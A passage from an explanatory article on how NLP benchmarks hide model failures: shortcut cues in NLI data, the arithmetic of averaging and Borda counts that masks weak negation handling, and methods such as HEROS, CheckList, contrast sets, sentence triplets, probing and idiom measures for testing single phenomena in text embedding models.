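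Cues that predict the label still occur, though. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark in which a model has to recognise the best of several answers to a prompt. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest cues involved features such as length and formatting. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label almost every time. That may be harmless, because a refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request. It's harder to see why formatting should predict whether an answer is on topic.

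### Available shortcuts and used ones

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any model uses the cues in RewardBench 2, and a model may well ignore a shortcut that would have worked. Srikanth and Rudinger make this objection to the hypothesis-only results. A person who learned NLI from SNLI could cheat by picking up the workers' habits, but might simply learn the task if shown both sentences. A classifier given only hypotheses is a different model from the one that scores 91%, so its 70% score proves that the cues exist but not that the 91% model uses them.

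To find out, they picked items that a model could get right from the hypothesis alone or from individual words, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the rewritten premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

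RoBERTa got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, while a classifier that used only words and short phrases got 16%. So RoBERTa did use the premise, but it may still rely partly on shortcuts, since 73% is well below its usual 91% and accuracy fell to 42% on items whose answer changed from neutral to entailment.

Elazar and colleagues automated the idea. They replace the premise with one from a random other item, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and count how often the model changes its answer. Models often passed even where the data contained strong cues, but how far they relied on those cues varied with the dataset and task. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the replacement as the number of examples in its prompt grew, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. The replacement test is fairly easy to pass, however. A model could tell a premise about a barking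 dog from one about men shuffling without any grasp of word order.

A more precise method is to remove one cue and leave the rest of the item alone. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite MNLI items so that a particular cue vanished but the right answer stayed the same, and measured

Δp = p(label | edited item) − p(label | original item)

where "label" is the answer that the cue suggests. If Δp is clearly negative, the model was relying on the cue. They tested ten cues that predict labels in MNLI. BERT relied on nine, including word overlap and negation, and RoBERTa on only six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten. The strength of a cue in the data is evidently a poor guide to whether a model uses it. The estimates are upper limits, because some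 edits removed several cues together, and a rewrite can change more than its author intends.

By this standard, HANS is better evidence than the hypothesis-only classifiers. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on its critical items, so a score of 0% on swapped roles is hard to explain unless the model was using the shortcut or something very similar. The edited premises support a milder conclusion, that RoBERTa uses both sentences but is still sometimes misled.

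The objection is a good defence of particular models, but not of the benchmark score. A model that uses the meaning of the sentences and one that counts the words they share can both do well on MNLI. The existence of that shortcut is enough to prevent someone who has only the MNLI scores from telling the two kinds of model apart.

If a model has trained on items similar to the critical ones, a better score on them doesn't show that it has learned the phenomenon. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, and BERT then did very well on HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the extra training, the results were uneven. BERT scored 0% on passives that do entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". It had probably seen only passives that don't entail the hypothesis and learned that passives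 never do. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, tested the retrained model with a method that divides the credit for a prediction between each word's presence and its position, by averaging how much the output changes when each is restored. The original BERT relied on which words occurred and not on their order, and the extra training raised its accuracy on HANS without fundamentally changing that.

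## How averaging hides a failure

Suppose a benchmark has correct labels, and no model can solve its negation items without understanding negation. A model could fail most of those items and still get a good overall score, because there are so few of them.

### Shares and accuracies

An accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = Σ pₖ · aₖ, where Σ pₖ = 1

Here pₖ is the share of items that phenomenon k decides, and aₖ is the model's accuracy on those items. Suppose negation decides 3% of the items, and two models score as follows:

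| | Share of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3% | 20% | 80% |
| Everything else | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Total | 100% | 87.9% | 87.8% |

Model A's total is 0.97 × 90 + 0.03 × 20 = 87.9. Model B's is 0.97 × 88 + 0.03 × 80, or about 87.8. A gets four out of five negation items wrong and still scores slightly higher overall. The 60-point gap on negation lowers A's total by only 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 points relative to B's, and A makes up for this by scoring two points higher on everything else.

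If only one of ten datasets contains negation, the gap contributes 0.18 points to their average. With 132 datasets, it contributes about 0.014. Averaging dilutes the gap further only if the other datasets lack negation. If negation decided 3% of the items in all ten, the gap would still contribute 1.8 points.

Readers also can't work out a model's accuracy on negation from its total score. If negation items make up 3% of the dataset, a total of 87.9% is compatible with any accuracy on them from 0% to 100%, since accuracy on the other items would only have to lie between 87.5% and 90.6%. A breakdown is much more informative, even with few items. If A gets 6 of the 30 negation items right in a 1,000-item dataset and B gets 24, the gap is very unlikely to be luck. But the 1.8-point difference between their totals could easily be noise, because each total would vary by about a point if someone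 drew a fresh sample of items. The same arithmetic applies within BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs, when someone averages its many contrasts into one total.

If only 3% of real uses depend on negation, A and B are about equally useful, as their totals suggest, provided that the benchmark has the same mix of items as real use and all mistakes are equally serious. But we can't infer from the rarity of negation in SNLI, for example, how often people use it in a search engine. And a model that ignores the "not" would give dangerously wrong answers to someone looking for drugs that are not safe during pregnancy.

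### A few misplaced pairs

STS scores aren't accuracies, but Spearman correlation also forgives failures that affect only a few pairs. Suppose a model puts n pairs in the right order, except for k pairs that belong in the middle and that it places at the top. Each of those k pairs is (n − k)/2 places too high, and each of the (n − k)/2 pairs that they overtook is k places too low. The squared differences add up to k(n² − k²)/4, so when k is small the formula gives

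ρ ≈ 1 − 1.5 · k/n

The STS Benchmark's validation set has 1,500 pairs, and negation matters in only about ten of them. If those ten belonged in the middle of the similarity ranking, a model that mistakenly put them all at the top could still score 0.99. The middle is realistic, since people rated the pair about girls with and without goggles 3 out of 5. If the ten belonged at the very bottom, the same mistake would lower the score to 0.96.

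Spearman correlation gives large errors extra weight because it squares the differences in rank. The canoe and goggles pairs lowered ρ a great deal in the earlier example, but they were two of only six pairs, and a phenomenon rarely makes up such a large share of a real dataset.

### Averages and Borda counts

Averaging datasets lets a strength in one kind of task cancel a weakness in another. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, three models have exactly the same overall score, which is the mean of five task types, including these three:

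| Model | Clustering | STS | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-2 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 | 73.9 |
| Jina-v5-Nano | 60.4 | 87.0 | 47.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.6 | 84.9 | 62.4 | 73.9 |

Anyone who needs a model for search can see from the separate columns that these three aren't interchangeable, but they can't see differences that don't have a column.

MMTEB's Borda count treats each task as a voter. In the usual version, a model gets one point for every model it beats on each task, and its score is the total. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose the method because earlier research had found it more robust for comparing language systems. It also avoids adding up metrics that aren't comparable, such as a correlation and a clustering score.

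But a Borda count ignores margins. Suppose nine of ten datasets are ordinary and the tenth tests only negation. Model A scores 90 on each of the nine and 20 on the tenth, while model B scores 88 and 80. B has the better average, 87.2 against 83.0, but A wins a two-model Borda count by nine points to one. So even when negation has its own dataset, the ranking can hide a severe failure that a plain average would reveal.

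The two methods can rank models differently. In MMTEB's published results, multilingual-mpnet-base has a higher Borda count than multilingual-e5-small, 830 points to 784, although its average score is 3.5 points lower. A Borda count can also exaggerate small differences. The leaderboard supports more than 300 models, and where many of them have nearly the same score on a dataset, a gain of 1.8 points could move a model up many places.

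### Removing predictable tasks

A phenomenon can also lose its items before anyone calculates an average. Enevoldsen and colleagues started their multilingual benchmark with 550 tasks and reduced them to 343 by dropping machine-translated data, datasets with unclear licences and very specialised ones. To save computing time, they then removed tasks whose scores they could predict from other tasks:

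1. Set aside one task and one model.
2. Using the other models, fit a linear regression that predicts scores on that task from scores on the remaining tasks.
3. Predict the missing model's score, and repeat until every model has a predicted score on every task.
4. Remove the task whose predicted scores correlate best with the real ones, then start again.

They stopped when even the most predictable task had a Spearman correlation below 0.8, or when they could remove no more tasks. They kept a task if the predictions were too far off in absolute terms, or if removing it would have left a task type without one of its languages. This left 132 tasks. For the English benchmark, they used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and went from 56 tasks to 41.

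If a dataset is devoted to one phenomenon, this procedure is more likely to keep it than to discard it. When models that do well elsewhere do badly on the dataset, the other tasks can't predict its scores, so it stays. An example may be PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, which contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The procedure kept PAWS-X, and Google's model in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) scores 61.2 on it, compared with 95 to 98 on three other paraphrase tasks in the same benchmark. But this low score barely affects the benchmark average. Raising it to 95 would add only about 0.26 points to the average over all 132 tasks.

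The procedure gives much less protection to a phenomenon such as negation when it decides only 3% of a dataset's items. The other 97% largely determine whether the dataset looks redundant, and removing it also removes its negation items. The procedure could also remove a dataset on which every model does badly but in the usual order. A regression can predict low scores as easily as high ones, and removing the dataset would hardly change the ranking, but users would no longer see that all the models do badly on it. A task may also be redundant only for the dozen or so models the researchers used, and still provide new information about a model with different training.

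An earlier quality check could have had a similar effect. The organisers ran two models on each proposed task and looked for faults in the task if scores were within two percentage points of guessing, nearly perfect, or about the same for both models. A good test of something neither model can do would trigger this search for faults. The organisers knew that a low score could mean the task was hard, and they could still accept it.

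### HEROS

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) gives the clearest early evidence that real models with equal scores can differ in this way. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments, such as "And that is why it is (or was) illegal.", and changed each one in six ways to make six sets of 1,000 minimal pairs.

| Set | What changes | In the example |
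|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A word becomes a synonym | "illegitimate" |
| Antonym | The same word becomes its opposite | "legal" |
| Random word | BERT fills the gap with an unrelated word | "here" |
| Typo | The word gets a spelling mistake | "illiegal" |
| Negation, main verb | The main verb gains or loses a "not" | "that is not why" |
| Negation, chosen word | The chosen word gains or loses a "not" | "not illegal" |

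The researchers picked the synonyms and antonyms in HEROS by hand. Each sentence pair differs in at most one content word, apart from any added or removed "not". On ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 100, HEROS pairs average 92.9, compared with 55.8 for the STS Benchmark and 61.2 for SICK. STS scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model treats nearly identical sentences.

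HEROS has no human ratings, because how similar a sentence is to its negation depends on the use. Instead, Chiang and colleagues compared each model's average similarity across the six sets. Some models give even unrelated sentences a high cosine, so they rescaled the cosines:

normalized similarity = (cos − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the model's average cosine over 250,000 random sentence pairs. A cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.75 if random pairs average 0.6, but 0.89 if they average 0.1.

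The HEROS paper tested 60 sentence encoders, which are embedding models for sentences. A large RoBERTa model and a smaller DistilRoBERTa model had almost the same average on a group of STS datasets, 81.07 and 81.12. But the RoBERTa model gave sentences and their negations very high similarity, while the DistilRoBERTa model didn't. Another two encoders, with averages of 81.77 and 81.57, also behaved very differently from each other on HEROS.

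Chiang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to training data. Encoders learn from pairs of texts that should have similar embeddings, and sometimes from pairs that shouldn't.

- **Question answering.** These encoders learned to match questions with answers, and they barely reacted to negation. "The shop is open on Sundays" and "The shop is not open on Sundays" both answer the same question, so both should be close to it.
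- **Paraphrases and NLI.** The DistilRoBERTa model belongs here. The training data included NLI pairs, where a contradiction serves as an example of a close but wrong match. Nearly all these encoders reacted strongly to negation and antonyms.
- **Everything available.** The RoBERTa model learned from 1.17 billion pairs in 32 datasets, of which NLI made up 0.24%. Most encoders with this training rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a version with one synonym.

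Encoders in different groups also differ in size and design, so this comparison alone can't prove that the training data made the difference. Better evidence comes from encoders that were first trained without labeled pairs and then on NLI. After the NLI training, their similarity scores fell considerably for negated sentences and antonyms but rose for synonyms. Size may matter too, since one very small encoder remained insensitive to negation despite paraphrase training.

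The results don't mean that the RoBERTa model is worse for every purpose. "The shop is not open on Sundays" may be a good search result for someone who asks about Sunday opening. But a user can't tell from the two STS averages that this choice exists.

### What newer models do

The encoders in HEROS are old, but later ones show the same pattern. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested ten encoders on the STS Benchmark and on SemAntoNeg, where a model has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates containing negations and antonyms. Guessing gives 33%. Here are six of them, with Pearson correlations multiplied by 100:

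| Encoder | STS Benchmark | SemAntoNeg accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 86.4 | 31.3% |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 86.8 | 35.3% |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 87.3 | 47.1% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 86.8 | 53.7% |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 88.6 | 65.8% |
| multilingual-e5 | 85.3 | 68.9% |

The second encoder is the RoBERTa model from HEROS. Its correlation is the same as bge-base's to one decimal place, but it does little better than guessing on SemAntoNeg. The most accurate model in the table has the lowest correlation. Newer encoders generally did better on negation. gte-Qwen2-7B, a larger encoder built on a language model, reached 82%, but SFR-Embedding-2, about the same size, reached only 59%.

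Some of these failures come from averaging inside the cosine. A cosine adds up contributions from hundreds of positions in the two embeddings, and most of them may reflect the topic. Cao used 200 training items to find the positions that best separate paraphrases from negations, and gave those positions more weight. This raised the average SemAntoNeg accuracy of eight newer encoders from 59% to 74% without changing the models, so their embeddings contained information about negation that the ordinary cosine mostly hid.

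In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) further trained an encoder, MPNet, on sentences with negations and with hedges such as "probably". They compared the original and retrained versions on 56 MTEB datasets and on NevIR, a search test with two queries and two documents that differ in negation. A model must rank the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25%. The original version had the higher MTEB average, 58.8 against 57.1, but scored only 8% on NevIR, while the retrained one scored 41%. Someone choosing by average would pick the version that does much worse than chance on negation. That choice could still be reasonable for ordinary search, because the extra training lowered the average retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8.

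*Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that most of the search models it tested still failed to account for negation. Language models that sort a whole list of documents at once did best, but worse than people.

*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested newer encoders on statements about categories, such as that an online gaming account is a kind of online account. A model is right when it rates a paraphrase as more similar to the original than a false statement in nearly the same words. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B got 74% right and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B only 22%, even though their STS means in *The Embedder's Dilemma* are nearly equal, at 85.7 and 86.2. The 22% should be treated with some caution, because the false statements tend to share more words with the original than the paraphrases do. When *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias,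 2026) matched the word overlap, the two best encoders ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79–90% of the time.

Current language models have this problem too. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on the same questions with and without a negation. Depending on the model, 37–71% of the answers to the negated questions repeated the original answer.

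Negation isn't always the hardest phenomenon for newer encoders, though. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) gave encoders a sentence in one of more than 275 languages and two English versions, one correct and one with a controlled change of meaning. Negation was the easiest of four changes to detect, ahead of swapped roles, antonyms and hypernyms, possibly because the foreign sentence usually shares few words with either English version, so word overlap adds little to the wrong version's similarity score. LaBSE averaged 88% over the four changes and the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 80%, although LaBSE is only eighth of twelve in MMTEB's published multilingual ranking.

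## Ways to build a test that isolates one phenomenon

Separate scores for negation or swapped roles come from controlled tests, in which one chosen phenomenon decides the right answer. Designers usually build such a test in five steps:

1. Name the phenomenon narrowly. "Semantic roles" might become "which of two animals is the agent of the verb".
2. Fix everything else that could influence the answer, such as vocabulary, sentence length and topic.
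3. Make the contrast. "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake".
4. Have people check that the sentences are grammatical and that the expected answers are right.
5. Run a baseline that should fail because it lacks the necessary information. A bag of words can't tell the two snake sentences apart, so if it beats guessing, something else is giving the answers away. Perhaps the snake does most of the biting in the test.

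Some well-known tests leave out one of the last two steps. The methods also differ in what they need and what they produce:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged items | Sentence pairs written by experts | A score for each phenomenon | Few items per phenomenon |
| Templates | Sentence frames and word lists | A failure rate for each test | The sentences are all alike |
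| Edited test items | Benchmark items and altered copies | The share of sets with every answer right | Slow to write |
| Triplets | A sentence, a paraphrase and a foil | The share ranked correctly by cosine | The foil may have the closer wording |
| Probing | Embeddings with labels | The accuracy of a trained classifier | Cosine may not reflect the result |

### Test suites of the 1990s

Linguists followed most of these steps long before anyone compared embeddings. In TSNLP, a European project that ended in 1996, researchers wrote about 5,000 items per language in English, French and German to test programs such as parsers and grammar checkers. In *TSNLP*, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues contrast such test suites with collections of ordinary text, which reflect natural usage but give the tester little control.

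Each TSNLP item focuses on a single phenomenon. The vocabulary is small, ambiguous words are rare, and the guidelines favour short statements without modifiers. Nearly two thirds of the items are deliberately ungrammatical. The researchers made these from correct sentences by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering something, so that "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". They also recorded which other phenomena each item presupposes. For example, an item about the objects a verb can take presupposes agreement between subject and verb, so a program that can't handle agreement may fail the item even if it handles objects correctly.

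Aerospatiale, an industrial partner in the project, ran the items through a commercial French grammar checker and got a result for each phenomenon instead of one total score. The checker did well on agreement but badly on complementation (the objects or clauses that a verb or adjective requires), and it often accepted ungrammatical sentences.

The FraCaS project, from the same years, covered meaning instead of grammar. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, later converted its 346 problems into a format suitable for NLI. Each has one or more premises and a question, and the answer is usually "yes", "no" or "don't know". Two of the problems show how a quantifier can change an inference:

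- "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey.
- "No delegate finished the report on time" doesn't imply that no delegate finished the report, because someone may have finished it late.

A true sentence with "some" stays true when "on time" is dropped, but one with "no" may not. A program that assumes a sentence always implies its shorter version would therefore get the "no" problem wrong.

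By later standards these two problems aren't a strict minimal pair, because the wording also changes from "survey" to "report". The answers are also unbalanced: "yes" is right for 52% of the problems and "no" for only 9%, so a program that always answered "yes" would look better than it should. Another 41 problems have more complicated answers, such as "Yes, on one reading" for a sentence that has two meanings even though experts controlled it carefully.

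### Expert-written items with tags

Wang and colleagues based the phenomena in GLUE's diagnostic examples roughly on FraCaS, but they started from real sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers. They edited each sentence to make a pair with nearly the same words, then labelled the pair in both directions. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't hold, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. They tagged this pair with quantifiers and double negation.

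Six language-technology researchers labelled a sample of 100 examples and averaged 0.80 on the scale where the best model scored 0.28, so the items were hard for the models but clear enough for people to answer. Wang and colleagues also tested two classifiers that saw only the hypothesis and so should fail. These got 32.7% and 36.4% right, about what guessing among three answers would give. But the classifiers were trained on SNLI and MNLI, so their failure rules out the cues found in those datasets but not necessarily others.

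The model that scored 0.28 overall scored 0.85 on universal quantifiers, and Wang and colleagues think it could often get these examples right just by noticing words such as "all". They advise using the tags to compare different models on one phenomenon, but not to compare one model's scores across phenomena, because some tags have easier examples than others. The small samples are another reason for caution, since 33 tags share only 1,100 examples.

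### Templates and behavioural tests

Templates can produce many more items. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool modelled on software testing, where engineers check a program's outputs without looking at its internal workings. The tester lists capabilities, such as negation and semantic roles, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

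- **Minimum functionality**: simple sentences with known answers.
- **Invariance**: a change that should leave the output alone, such as replacing one place name with another in a customer's complaint.
- **Directional expectation**: a change that should move the output in a known direction or not at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline shouldn't make its sentiment more positive. In tests of this kind, Google's sentiment service gave a noticeably more positive score 34.6% of the time.

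Invariance and directional tests don't need labels, so testers can apply them to any text. A template for a minimum functionality test might be "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]". Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things would give 1,000 sentences, all with the same right answer. CheckList also uses RoBERTa to suggest words for the gaps, and the tester can filter these suggestions.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates in per cent for three kinds of negation.

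| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

BERT was 91.5% accurate on ordinary film reviews that contain a negation, and RoBERTa was 93.9% accurate. Scoring the negated examples in an existing benchmark separately would have hidden these failures, as it did for RoBERTa on MNLI.

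A template can also measure the wrong thing. BERT and RoBERTa, which had trained only on positive and negative reviews, failed more than 95% of the time on sentences such as "This is not an international flight", where the right answer is "neutral". The failures reflect the missing category more than a problem with negation. Sentences from one template are also so similar that 1,000 failures may amount to a single mistake. Passing is weak evidence too. The commercial services always rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the services fair.

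CheckList helped people find faults. In a small experiment, 18 people with experience in language technology spent two hours testing a BERT classifier for duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating. Those given a list of capabilities to test found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. Most of the gain evidently came from the list, which names the phenomena to test. Microsoft's sentiment team also found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour CheckList session, although it already had in-house tests for negation.

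### Small edits to existing items

Template sentences don't look much like the text in most benchmarks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead had experts make small changes to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changed. In one item, a colonel followed a normal progression "once" she was picked as an astronaut, and the model must decide which event came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so a model that relies on cues there will get one version wrong.

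An item and its altered copies form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Besides accuracy, they report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every answer right. With two possible answers and one altered copy, guessing would give a consistency of 25%. Results for five of the datasets are below, with scores out of 100.

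| Dataset | Original items | Altered items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES (order of events) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref (what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A parser with 95.7% accuracy on a standard parsing test rarely got both sentences in such a pair right, because it relied mostly on the words before the phrase rather than the words in it.

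The altered items might be harder. To check, researchers who hadn't written the changes answered items from four of the datasets. Their score on IMDb hardly moved, from 94.3 to 93.9, while BERT's fell by almost ten points. On Quoref their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so harder items may explain nearly half of the model's 15-point drop. There is no human comparison for DROP, where the model's score fell most, and some of its new questions were written to require extra reasoning. But the model scored 67.5 on the questions with extra steps and 47.3 on those that reordered events, so extra difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

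Most items took one to three minutes to alter, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000, although a parsing item took about 15 minutes. Gardner and colleagues recommend altering items without looking at a model's answers, which would bias the test towards that model's mistakes. They also point out that contrast sets can prove a model wrong but not right, since nobody can write every possible variation of a sentence.

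### Sentence triplets

An embedding model doesn't give answers that a tester can mark right or wrong, and there is no correct cosine for a sentence and its negation. Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018), in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, avoided this problem by comparing two cosines. They combined an original sentence S with a sentence S⁺ that means nearly the same and a foil S* that doesn't. The model is right if

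cos(S, S⁺) > cos(S, S*)

For semantic roles, one triplet is:

- S: "Lilly loves Imogen."
- S⁺: "Imogen is loved by Lilly."
- S*: "Imogen loves Lilly."

For negation, S⁺ is the original sentence with its verb replaced by a synonym, and S* is the original with a "not" added or removed. Simple rules produced both versions, and people checked their grammar and meaning because a dictionary synonym doesn't fit every sentence. *Sentence Smith* later used the same kind of comparison but edited a graph of the sentence's meaning instead of its words.

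None of the five embedding methods that Zhu and colleagues tested got more than 4.71% of the role triplets right, although guessing would give 50%. The results for negation ranged from 6.82% to 91.10%. Simple averages of word vectors did badly on negation because adding one common word like "not" hardly changes the average.

Accuracies this far below guessing are partly due to the wording. "Imogen loves Lilly" has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "is" and "by". Zhu and colleagues' average cosines allow a fairer comparison, between the passive and each of the two active sentences, because the active sentences contain the same words. For Skip-Thought, a model trained to predict neighbouring sentences, the passive had an average cosine of 0.834 with the sentence that meant the same and 0.823 with the reversed one. For InferSent, the reversed sentence was slightly closer,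 at 0.941 against 0.937. Even in this comparison, both models barely separated the two meanings on average.

High scores need the same caution. InferSent scored highest on negation, at 91.10%, but it may only have reacted to the word "not", since it handled negation badly in Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons.

### Probing

Cao's reweighting of embedding positions showed that an embedding can contain information that cosine similarity mostly hides. Probing tests for such information directly. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a property of a text from its embedding, without changing the embedding model. If the probe succeeds on new sentences and can't get the answer any other way, the embedding must contain information about that property.

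In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) used two such tasks. In the role task, the probe receives a noun, a verb and the embedding of a sentence that contains both, and must predict whether the noun is the verb's agent. For "professor", "help" and "the professor helped the student", the answer is yes. Other sentences use passives and relative clauses, so the agent doesn't always come first. In the negation task, the probe must predict whether a given verb is negated. Every sentence has two verbs and one negation, so the presence of "not" alone doesn't reveal the answer. For each task, they trained the probe on 4,000 items and tested it on 1,000 others.

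Ettinger and colleagues used a bag-of-words model as their main control. It averages word vectors, so it can't record who did what to whom. In an earlier study, a probe had predicted word order from such averages with 70% accuracy, presumably because some words usually come before others in any text. Ettinger and colleagues generated their sentences with a program that removed such regularities, and they kept some noun and verb combinations out of the training data for the role task. Their bag-of-words model identified which words were in a sentence almost perfectly, but scored 51.3% on roles and 50.9% on negation, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing the embeddings with random numbers also reduced accuracy to chance.

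Two models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 50% throughout.

| Model | Negation, triplets | Negation, probe | Roles, triplets | Roles, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 13.1 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 51.3 |
| Skip-Thought | 78.2 | 96.6 | 4.7 | 62.3 |
| InferSent | 91.1 | 97.2 | 2.2 | 50.1 |

The studies used different sentences and word vectors, so small differences between their results mean little. But Skip-Thought's embeddings clearly contained some information about roles, even though cosine similarity ranked the reversed sentence closer to the original than the passive almost every time. A good probing result shows that the information is present, not that cosine similarity reflects it. If cosine similarity doesn't reflect it, a search engine that ranks documents by cosine won't benefit from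 it.

A model can also do well on a probing task for a simpler reason than the task's designers intended. In the negation task, adverbs separate the "not" from its verb, but the negated verb is still the next verb in the sentence. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to connect a negation to whichever verb comes next. This would explain why a version of Skip-Thought that devotes half its embedding to processing the sentence backwards scored only 74.7%, although the smaller space left for processing it forwards could also be responsible.

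In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) object more broadly that when a probe learns from 100,000 examples, as some do, its success may show what a classifier can learn rather than what the embeddings represent. The controls in Ettinger and colleagues' study partly answer this objection, because a probe that succeeds with real embeddings but fails with random numbers must be getting something from the embeddings. The controls don't show how easily other programs could use that information.

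Zhu and de Melo's alternative requires no trained probe. If A is to B as C is to D, they look for the D whose embedding has the highest cosine with

v(B) − v(A) + v(C)

where v is the embedding of a sentence. In one example, A is "There is no deer jumping a fence", B is "A deer is jumping over the fence" and C is "There is no boy hitting the football". The right choice for D is "A boy is hitting the football", and the wrong ones include the same sentence with "not" and a version with its words out of order. They found that models differ substantially on such analogies. This is a demanding test, though, since an embedding could represent negation perfectly well without shifting by the same amount in every sentence.

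### Idioms

Some phenomena don't depend on any word that a tester could insert, remove or reverse. In the idiom "black box", neither word carries the special meaning alone, so no single-word edit can turn that meaning on or off while keeping everything else the same. Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜺-compositionality*, instead measure how much a synonym disturbs a sentence. Replacing "black" with "dark" should matter little if a model builds the meaning of "black box" from its parts, and more if it treats the phrase as a unit. Their measure is

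ε = d(in the sentence) / d(alone) − 1

where d is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine, between the embeddings of the two alternatives. Suppose "black" and "dark" are 0.20 apart alone, and the two versions of the sentence are 0.03 apart. Then ε is 0.03/0.20 − 1, or −0.85.

The idiom's ε means little by itself because most of the sentence is the same in both versions, so the distance would shrink even if the model treated "black box" as a unit. Wold and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline from two synonyms in the same sentence, such as "dark box" and "dim box", neither of which is an idiom. If "dark" and "dim" are 0.25 apart alone and 0.025 apart in the sentence, the baseline is −0.90. The idiom's ε is higher, which suggests that replacing "black" changed more than the colour.

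They repeated this for 275 two-word compounds in 825 sentences. People had already classified the compounds as transparent (such as "winter solstice"), partly idiomatic ("face value") or fully idiomatic ("hot potato"). The table shows roughly how often the ε of the original compound exceeded its baseline. Larger differences count more, and 50% means no overall difference.

| Model | Transparent | Partly idiomatic | Idiomatic |
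|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 34.6 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| Multilingual E5 | 42.0 | 60.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 62.2 | 72.6 | 78.8 |
| ModernBERT (averaged tokens) | 46.7 | 47.2 | 44.4 |

E5 comes closest to the human classification, because it is below 50% for transparent compounds and well above 50% for the other two groups. The Qwen model seems to treat even transparent compounds partly as units, and idioms more so. ModernBERT, which was not specifically trained to produce embeddings, barely distinguishes the three groups.

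The increase from transparent compounds to idioms is better evidence than any single percentage. "Black box" is a far more common phrase than "dark box", so a model may react to the unfamiliar phrase as well as to the lost idiom. Familiarity should affect common transparent compounds too, so it is less likely to explain the increase, though it could if the idioms differ more in frequency from their substitutes than the compounds do. The dataset also has faults, such as turning "an acid test" into "an sour test" and treating "apple" and "pear" as synonyms.

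Wold and colleagues don't assume a higher score is better. A model that builds meanings from individual words may misread "it's raining cats and dogs", but could have an advantage with a playful variation such as "it's raining tigers and wolves".

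## Generating test pairs by editing meaning graphs

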